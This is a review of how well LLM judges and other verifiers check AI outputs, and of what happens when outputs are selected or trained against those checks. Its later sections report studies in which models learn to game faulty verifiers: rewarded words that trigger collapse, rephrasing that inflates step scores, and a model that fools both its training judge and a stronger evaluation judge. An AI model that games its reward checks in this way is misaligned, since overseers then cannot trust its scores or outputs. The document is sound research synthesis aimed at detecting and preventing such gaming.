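Nie and colleagues took *UQ*'s questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and used rules, language models and human reviewers to choose 500 that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Most are about mathematics and science, but some ask for the title of a half-remembered science fiction story.

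Their main validator has three stages. First, a model tries to infer the question from the answer, then compares its guess with the real question. This catches answers that don't address what the person asked. Second, the model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors. Third, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. In the three-round version, the model gives three verdicts at each stage, and an answer goes on to the next stage only if all three are yes, so it needs nine yeses to pass.

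### Precision and recall on exam questions

These are the results on 500 exam questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 was the judge, except in the last row, where Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve:

| Validator | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple question | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| One correctness check | 22% | 50% | 26% |
| Five correctness checks, all yes | 26% | 14% | 6% |
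| Three stages, one round | 24% | 42% | 20% |
| Three stages, three rounds | 31% | 34% | 11% |
| Three stages, five rounds | 26% | 25% | 10% |
| Three stages, three rounds, two models | 40% | 25% | 6% |

The last column is inferred from the earlier estimate that about 65 of the 500 answers were correct. By that estimate, even the two-model pipeline was slightly less accurate than rejecting all 500 answers.

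The two-model pipeline accepted about 16 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Asking o3 the correctness question five times led to 9 correct answers and 25 wrong ones being accepted. Asking different questions and using a second model therefore seem to have helped more than repeating one question. With only 40 accepted answers, though, the two-model pipeline's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%.

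Going from three rounds to five removed about six correct answers and only about four wrong ones. A shared blind spot can cause this, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. With o3-mini as the judge, the three-round pipeline accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers, despite having nine chances to reject each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked one simple question, accepted 91% of the correct answers and about 89% of the wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

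Nie and colleagues also compared the share of each model's answers that a validator accepted with the share that were correct. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers most, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated every model's answers. The three-round o3 pipeline removed most of this bias. But a pipeline can accept about the right number of answers and still accept many wrong ones. In the table's test, this pipeline accepted about 71 answers when about 64 were correct, and 49 of the 71 were wrong.

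Model rankings changed from one validator to another, with no clear relation to the validators' strength. The o3 pipeline's ranking matched the true ranking, but nobody can confirm that it still does on unsolved questions.

### Human review of the unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues then ran the three-round o3 pipeline on eight models' answers to the unsolved questions. The pipeline passed o3-pro's answers to 75 of the 500 questions, the most of any model, and none of GPT-4o's. For 144 questions, it passed at least one model's answer.

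Experts and some of the original askers checked answers to 91 of these 144 questions and found correct answers to 10. This 11% probably understates the pipeline's precision, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than correct ones, so reviewers finished checking more of the wrong ones. Depending on the answers to the 53 unchecked questions, the share of all 144 with a correct answer could range from 7% to 44%.

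Precision should also be lower on unsolved questions because fewer answers are correct to begin with. On the exam questions, passing the o3 pipeline multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 3. If the same held for unsolved questions, a precision of 11% would mean that about 4% of answers were correct before checking, compared with 13% on the exam.

Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The judge couldn't search the web, so all nine verdicts relied on its memory and were not much use for checking whether a reference was real.

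High agreement with human reviewers can be misleading when almost all the answers are wrong. In a smaller test, people reviewed 100 answers from four models and agreed with the validator on 98. They judged only one of the 100 correct, so a validator that rejected every answer would have matched their judgments on 99.

Unsolved questions can also change after a benchmark comes out. One *UQ* question asks for a problem that takes exponential time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Since OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, an answer would no longer show that any problem is hard.

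### Near misses and flawed proofs

In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that judges from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On 100 ordinary cases, the judge's verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. The researchers then altered successful runs. Some changes produced near misses, which are wrong in one small detail, such as a file saved in a folder that looked like the right one. Other changes were harmless, such as resizing a window. The judge accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants.

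The precision of a judge with these error rates depends on how often agents succeed at the task. In the same study, agents succeeded on 18% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest, which would give the judge a precision of 63% and 25% respectively. The real figures are probably higher, because most failures are cruder than a near miss and should be easier to catch.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on errors that models had made themselves. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent mathematics competition problems, most of which required a proof. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or relied on an earlier error. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

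The study reports two kinds of average for each verifier's success on correct and incorrect steps. Together, they imply these approximate error rates:

| Verifier | Good steps rejected | Bad steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 86% |

The weaker verifiers approved nearly everything. In one example, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. The human reviewers caught the error, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

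Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a verifier trained to score mathematical steps, scored 78.3 out of 100 for finding the first error on the older ProcessBench, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, which has harder problems and stronger generators.

Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for judging steps from 61 to 75. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B was barely better than one attempt. For the dinner plan, having a judge work through the ingredients carefully once is probably better than asking for 16 quick opinions.

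More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's proof steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This result is easy to achieve. A verifier that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps that were written correctly, which would make the two shares equal. Catching one error without rejecting a correct step would then be enough to make judging look easier than writing.

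### Verifiers that reject good work

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve puzzles and check its own answers. If GPT-4 rejected an answer, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this with a setup in which a sound program checked each answer and told GPT-4 only whether the answer was right.

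The four puzzles were making 24 from four numbers, colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours, and solving the ordinary and disguised versions of Blocks World.

| Puzzle | First answer correct | After GPT-4 checks itself | After a program checks | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
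| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

Self-checking made the results worse on every puzzle except ordinary Blocks World. On the colouring puzzles, GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer, tried again and often ended with a wrong one. Its accuracy as a verifier made it look more reliable than it was. On disguised Blocks World, 79.6% of its verdicts were right, but rejecting every answer would have scored 79.4%.

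The program helped mainly by identifying correct answers. When the researchers asked the original question up to 15 times and used the program to pick out a correct answer, GPT-4 solved 40% of the colouring puzzles and 68% of the Blocks World ones. More detailed feedback made a clear difference only in Blocks World, where naming the first error raised the share of puzzles solved to 87%.

Models much newer than GPT-4 still reject good work when they have to write the checks as programs. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks, such as fixing software or handling a bank customer's request. Each model saw the instructions and the working environment, then wrote a program to decide whether any proposed solution was valid. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts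 to fool the check.

The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its programs rejected 95% of invalid solutions and accepted 67% of valid ones. Resistance to cheating is misleading on its own. On tasks that changed a database or other stored information, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the deliberate attacks but also rejected 77% of the valid solutions.

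In the records the researchers examined, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. One banking program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup. A dinner checker would make a similar mistake if it recognised only 20 oven-free dishes and rejected everything else on Wednesday.

The models tested their programs, but often with solutions that shared the program's mistaken assumption. In other cases, they submitted a program that had never accepted a correct solution. If the family's model wrote both the list of 20 dishes and the test plans, every test plan would probably use dishes from the list. Somebody should also test the checker on a good dinner its author didn't think of.

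Yin and colleagues found faults in established benchmarks too. They dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of defects in the original checks or answer keys. For 35 of those 45, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### When two judges give different success rates

Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, studied plausibility checks. They had models write sentences for psychology experiments, in sets of four that ranged from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. In one set, the sentences differ only in who catches a ball on a soccer field: a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. To get the top grade, a set needed four sentences at the right levels of plausibility, a suitable scene, and four people who would look different in a photograph.

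The researchers graded first drafts and revised versions with two judges:

| Generator | Version | Top grade, GPT-5.1 as judge | Top grade, Qwen3-30B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | First draft | 28.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Revised | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First draft | 28.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Revised | 74.5% | 56.4% |

When GPT-5.1 graded the sets, revision more than doubled the success rate. When Qwen graded them, revision made GPT-5.1's sets worse and Claude's slightly better. GPT-5.1 also appears to have given the feedback that guided the revisions, so its grades may have risen partly because the revisions followed its own feedback.

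There is some reason to trust GPT-5.1 more. Eight students rated 120 of the sentences, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another (0.530 versus 0.529, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When GPT-5.1 judged only the plausibility levels, the share of its own sets that passed rose from 52% to 87% after revision.

But the best judge was right only 57% of the time on sentences meant to be somewhat implausible, such as the hockey player's. Nobody validated the photograph check, because the students had to imagine the pictures and their agreement was low (0.28 on whether a profession would be recognisable). To establish how much revision helped, people would have to rate the drafts and revisions without knowing which was which.

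### Giving better verifiers more weight

With several imperfect verifiers, an evaluator can give the better ones more influence. Suppose 20% of dinner plans are good and three verifiers have these acceptance rates:

| Verifier | Good plans accepted (t) | Bad plans accepted (f) | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1/7 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1/3 |
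| C | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If A rejects a plan while B and C accept it, a majority vote accepts the plan even though it has only an 8% chance of being good. A's rejection multiplies the starting odds of 1/4 by 1/7, while the approvals from B and C multiply them by only 2 and 1.2, leaving odds of about 0.09.

Measuring t and f directly requires many labelled plans. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present a method called Weaver that estimates them mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It assumes that the verifiers make independent mistakes once we know whether a candidate is good. If π is the base rate, the chance that verifiers i and j both accept a candidate is then:

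$$P(\text{both accept}) = \pi\, t_i t_j + (1-\pi)\, f_i f_j$$

For A and B, this is 24%. Overall, A accepts 42% of plans and B accepts 48%, so two unrelated verifiers with these acceptance rates would both accept only about 20%. The excess agreement has a simple form:

$$P(\text{both accept}) - P(i \text{ accepts})\,P(j \text{ accepts}) = \pi(1-\pi)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j)$$

Three verifiers make three pairs, which give three equations. If we know the base rate and assume that each verifier is better than chance, we can solve these equations for each verifier's t − f. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives t and f separately. Weaver fits such equations to all its verifiers at once. It estimates the base rate and other basic statistics from labels for about 1% of the questions, which is five to ten in a typical dataset.

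The independence assumption is a serious weakness. If A and B both accept every romesco plan, they will agree more often, and the method will treat the extra agreement as evidence that both are accurate. It can therefore give verifiers more weight because they make the same mistakes.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 verifiers, each either an LLM judge or a model trained to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2%, and the answer Weaver chose 87.7%, which is close to the 91.9% that a perfect verifier would have reached.

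This large gain may not carry over to open-ended outputs such as dinner plans. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, so an answer can be correct even when its reasoning is wrong. Weaver was also less effective on harder mathematics problems where few of the candidates were correct. Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computing, although a small model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with far less.

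Room and poster designs are closer to the dinner plan because each request has many good answers. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, had GPT-5.4 write 50 checking programs for each of 26 requests, such as a bedroom with matching nightstands. The programs could measure distances, directions and overlaps. A person labelled about 10 designs per request, and Weaver combined the programs' verdicts on both the labelled and unlabelled designs.

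These are the average F1 scores:

| Method | Rooms | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of LLM judges | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Majority vote of the programs | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Weaver with the programs | 0.84 | 0.79 |

For rooms, most of the improvement came from using programs instead of LLM judges. Weighting mattered more for posters, where many programs rejected good designs. On one poster request, a majority vote scored 0.06, while the program that did best on the labelled examples scored 0.95.

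The verifier also helped produce better rooms. On five requests, one human evaluator accepted 23.4% of the original generator's designs. When the generator could revise its designs using the programs' error messages, the evaluator accepted 89.6%. Feedback from an LLM judge that could see the room raised the figure to only 40.8%. Another evaluator might have accepted different designs.

Weaver worked on these programs only after the researchers used the labelled examples to remove the worst ones. It also needed at least 100 designs, some good and some bad, though similar requests could share a set. This much setup makes little sense for a family planning one week of meals, but a meal-planning company could reuse the same verifier for thousands of customers with nut allergies.

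### What an audit must report

Suppose the company asks dietitians to label 300 dinner plans and then runs its verifier on them, with these invented results:

| Plans | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with familiar dinners | 60 | 54 |
| Good, with unusual dinners | 40 | 22 |
| Bad, with obvious faults | 160 | 16 |
| Bad in one small detail | 40 | 14 |

The verifier judges 82% of the plans correctly. It rejects 24% of the good plans and accepts 15% of the bad ones, and the audit should report both rates. It should also break them down by type of plan, because the verifier rejects 45% of the good plans with unusual dinners and accepts 35% of the near misses. A customer who likes unusual food would get poor service, and one with a nut allergy could be in danger.

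If a fault is dangerous, the test needs a large sample of near misses. If a verifier accepts none of 30 plans with hidden nuts, its true acceptance rate for such plans could still be about 10%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the company would need to test about 300 such plans with no false acceptances.

The company can't get the base rate from these 300 plans, because it chose how many good and bad ones to include. It needs people to label a separate random sample of the generator's output. With that base rate, it can estimate what share of the accepted plans are good and compare the verifier with accepting or rejecting everything.

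At least two dietitians should label the same plans independently, and the audit should report how often they agree with each other and with the verifier. It should report these rates separately for good plans, bad plans and near misses, since a high overall figure can come almost entirely from easy rejections. Where the dietitians often disagree, such as on whether a menu has enough variety, the company should rewrite the question or leave the decision to the customer.

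## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass the checks

The meal-planning company's audit used 300 plans that had not been selected for their scores. In use, the company might have a model write 100 plans for each customer and send the one with the highest score, or train the model on the verifier's verdicts. The plans that reach customers are then no longer a typical sample. Both methods favor plans that the verifier overrates, so a mistake too rare to matter in the audit can affect which plan a customer receives.

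### Keeping the best of many candidates

Best-of-N selection means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest verifier score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how much this helps when scores and true quality are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and quality rises in a straight line with the score, apart from random scatter. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, a candidate's quality G depends on its score P like this:

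$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Here r is the correlation between score and quality, and Z is random noise unrelated to the scores. Choosing the highest score reveals nothing about Z, so Z is zero on average for the chosen candidate. This leaves:

$$\text{expected quality of the chosen candidate} = r \times \text{expected highest score among } N$$

A perfect verifier has r = 1, so selecting with an imperfect one gives a fraction r of the perfect verifier's gain. With r = 0.5, the company would need to choose from nearly 600 plans to get the same improvement as choosing from 10 with a perfect verifier.

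In this model, more candidates always help. That can change if the highest scores come from errors. Suppose another verifier scores 99% of plans perfectly, but misreads a price in the other 1% and gives them its top score. Suppose also that the misread plans are of average quality. These are the expected gains in standard deviations:

| Plans written | Perfect verifier | Normal errors, r = 0.5 | Misreads 1% of plans |
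|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.00 |

When the company chooses from 10 plans, the verifier that misreads some plans is still nearly perfect. A batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains a plan it misreads, so using the verifier is no better than picking at random. If the misread plans were worse than average, customers would be better off with the first plan the model wrote. An audit of 100 random plans would include no misread plans 37% of the time.

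Reddy M and Karmakar tested selection on short computer programs, whose quality can be measured by running them. In a small test, a verifier that looked only at surface features chose better programs as the number of candidates grew to about 512. With 2,048 candidates, the quality of its choice had fallen to 0.10 out of 1, while a perfect verifier reached 0.83. In a larger test, the quality of a similar verifier's choices levelled off rather than declining, and a stronger verifier's choices were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

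They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write code, then had Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge it without running it. On a measure where a perfect verifier always scores 1, Haiku's score fell from 0.84 when choosing between 2 programs to 0.73 when choosing from 32. Sonnet's fell from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be chance. The correlation between these judges' scores and true quality was only about 0.12, so the formula would have badly underestimated them. The company would be safer measuring the quality of the plans it selects than predicting it from a correlation.

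The weaker judge can overrate programs even when the generator isn't deceptive. Among 32 ordinary programs for each problem, the most overrated one scored 0.53 higher with this judge than in the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used the test results to find these programs, so this is a worst case, not what selection would normally choose.

### How far a learned score can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this problem. It studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then looked for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

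The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection with up to 60,000 candidates, the large model's score fitted this curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the generator normally produces, and it grows slowly with N. The constant α reflects the initial benefit and β the damage. In the formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

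Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because normally distributed errors would only have made the gain smaller. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. More training data and larger reward models reduced the damage.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add an estimate of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed shift in the model's answers (roughly the square of Gao's d), the achievable gain grows like this:

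$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The formula fitted their experiments well, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of the data, because increasing K faster adds risk without adding gain. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

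### Random errors mostly slow training

Training can put more pressure on a verifier than selection does, because each round makes the kinds of output the verifier accepts more common in the next. In a typical set-up, the model writes several answers to a question and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random errors occur regardless of an answer's content, while systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer that a model can learn to produce.

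For random errors, the direction of learning depends on one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-acceptance rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

J is the chance that a good answer passes, t, minus the chance that a bad one does, f. If a share p of the answers is bad, the average reward is (1 − p)t + pf. Good answers then score pJ above the average, and bad ones score (1 − p)J below it. If J is positive, the model learns to write good answers, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, good and bad answers earn the same reward and learning stops. If J is negative, the model learns to write bad answers.

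Rad, Filom and colleagues derived this result in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and tested it by adding random errors to the checks on a model's Python code. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, but real training runs end sooner. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Without errors, it was 20.8.

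A verifier that is much better for filtering outputs isn't necessarily much better for training. Filtering depends on the ratio t/f, which was about 12 times as high for the strict maths verifier described earlier as for the lenient one. But if the verifiers' errors were random, their usefulness for training would depend on J, which is 0.59 for the strict verifier and 0.50 for the lenient one, so they would be almost equally useful.

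Models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Another study found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, so a positive J does not guarantee a good result.

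### Errors that a model can learn to use

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors on sums with decimals. They trained two models with a perfect verifier, then repeated the training with different errors built into it. This is how often the models were right at the end of each run:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
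| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing one particular word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a different word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

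The 85.6% and 0.6% come from separate runs that both started at about 20%, so the faulty verifier made Qwen lose nearly all the ability it started with.

J doesn't account for this collapse. The faulty verifier accepted every right answer, so t was 1 and J could not fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, the worst outcome would then be no learning. But that theory assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and this verifier accepted every wrong answer that contained the rewarded word and rejected the rest.

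The two words had such different effects because they came with different ways of answering. One usually appeared in answers with sound reasoning, so training preserved that reasoning but did little to improve it. The other appeared with an approach that usually gave the wrong result, and training made that approach dominant. Similarly, if the dinner-plan verifier passes every dinner with romesco but sometimes rejects other good dinners, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to include romesco in every dinner.

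The effect of rewarding a habit also depends on how common it is before training. Egashira and colleagues tested two phrases that were about equally associated with wrong answers. Rewarding the one that appeared in 12.8% of the model's answers before training led to a final accuracy of about 2%. Rewarding the other, which appeared in 5.9%, led to a final accuracy of about 89%.

A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the model's final accuracy. In one comparison, one verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and another accepted them on only one side. The second had a lower false-acceptance rate at the start but led to worse final accuracy. The pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses also appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the errors were artificial, and real verifiers probably make several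 kinds at once.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar problem in existing verifiers that score each step of a maths solution. Rephrasing fixed solutions changed the scores of two such verifiers by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so the verifiers seemed unaffected by style. The researchers then trained a small model to earn high scores, and its average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered the reward to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had come from wording. In the worst cases, rewards passed 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right.

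Some of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey train models on checklists. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited checklist items that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges working without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge can apply a checklist more accurately, but it can't add items that the checklist is missing.

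### Training on answers that pass staged checks

The evidence is more favourable when developers filter strictly and train only once. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), a model improves by training on its own answers to questions without an answer key. It writes eight answers to each question, then checks them in three stages modelled on *UQ*'s validators, with five verdicts per stage. An answer enters the training data only if all 15 verdicts are positive.

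The table shows the average gain over two tests in each subject, in percentage points:

| Model | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Filtering was necessary for code, where training on unfiltered answers made the 4B model worse. On maths, the 4B model gained 8.4 points with the staged checks and 4.9 with five verdicts on a single correctness question. The staged checks may have done better because they asked different questions, but they also required three times as many positive verdicts, so some of the improvement could come from strictness alone.

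Training also shifted most of the computation from everyday use to the training stage. Running the same checks on each new maths problem took up to 168 model calls, while the trained model needed only one and did better in five of six comparisons.

These results don't show that a model can safely keep training on its own approval. Lee and Liang built each training set once, so the model could not adapt to the verifier over many rounds. They also used tests with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Gupta and Joshi describe a riskier design that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

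Lee and Liang warn that their method could reinforce systematic mistakes, because a model that approves its own errors then trains on them.

### Training on choices to improve writing

Another approach avoids scoring free-form answers for most of the training. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 requests, each with two responses, one of which a preference dataset marked as better. The model had to reason about the two responses and choose the better one, and a program checked its choice. The researchers then tested whether this training improved the model's own writing.

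A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.47 after ordinary training with a reward model. The gain of 3.29 points fell to 1.75 when both methods used the same requests. The gain was 2.30 for a smaller reasoning model and 0.50 for a model without built-in reasoning. Nearly half of the 3.29 points came from AlpacaEval, so the improvement was uneven across the benchmarks.

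The preference labels alone don't explain the result, because another standard method that trained directly on the preferred and rejected responses scored only 33.77. This is some evidence that practice at choosing can improve writing, even though a score on choice questions can't reliably replace a test of the writing.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the model only on choices, its answers became much shorter, so they had to mix in a small amount of training with a reward model. This brings back a score that the model could learn to exploit, although the score has a low weight. The "correct" option is also only the one labeled as preferred in the dataset. If the people or models that labeled the data liked a tasty menu and overlooked the cashews, the program would reward the model for doing the same.

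### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a held-out check, which the company never uses to select plans or train the model. If the training score rises while the held-out score stays flat, this suggests that the model is learning to pass the verifier's checks without producing better outputs. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, faulty software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on the held-out check changed by only 0.20. The held-out check detected the problem but did not fix it. It also stops being held out if the company keeps choosing whichever version of the model scores best on it.

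A second LLM judge may not be independent enough to serve as a held-out check, since LLM judges share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to exploit the judge used in training and also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure its true quality. For the nut rule, looking up every ingredient in an allergen database would be a better held-out check than asking another model.

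People should also regularly audit the selected outputs, since a verifier's error rates can change with the generator. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For the company, dietitians would label fresh samples of both accepted and rejected plans, since false rejections can be found only among the rejected plans.

Auditing the outputs that a verifier selects can also provide better data for training it. In Reddy M and Karmakar's larger program test, 300 labels on programs the verifier had selected improved it more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. This advantage didn't appear on real code with a very weak verifier. The labels came from running the programs, so the study doesn't show how well human audits would work.

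The last safeguard is to update the verifier along with the generator. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curves that regularly collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model would increase the final gain, but they didn't test it. Reddy M and Karmakar tested retraining with a model learning to write code. When the verifier stayed fixed, its scores rose while the code's real success fell by 90%. When they retrained the verifier on true results for 10% of the outputs, real success stayed six times as high as with the fixed verifier. Retraining on an LLM judge's labels worked less well. An automatic alarm for verifier drift failed its first test, which is a reason for the company not to rely on one to decide when to update.

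Retraining a judge on its known failures doesn't remove every weakness. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen before. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Occasional use of a trusted verifier has similar limits. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used a perfect verifier on every tenth training step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the behavior that the faulty verifier rewarded. Dietitians couldn't check half of all training steps, so if an audit finds a collapse, the company should stop training and fix the verifier.

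Pass rates from before and after a verifier update also aren't directly comparable. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% after an update, the plans may be better or the new verifier may be more lenient. The company should therefore keep a sample of old plans and score them again with each new version.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences during training against false acceptances that a model can learn to exploit. Each study covered one task or a few models. No defence in their survey has been shown to work against every kind of error. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to combine defences with less selection and training against the checks, by choosing from 10 plans instead of 1,000 and by stopping training when the held-out score stops improving.
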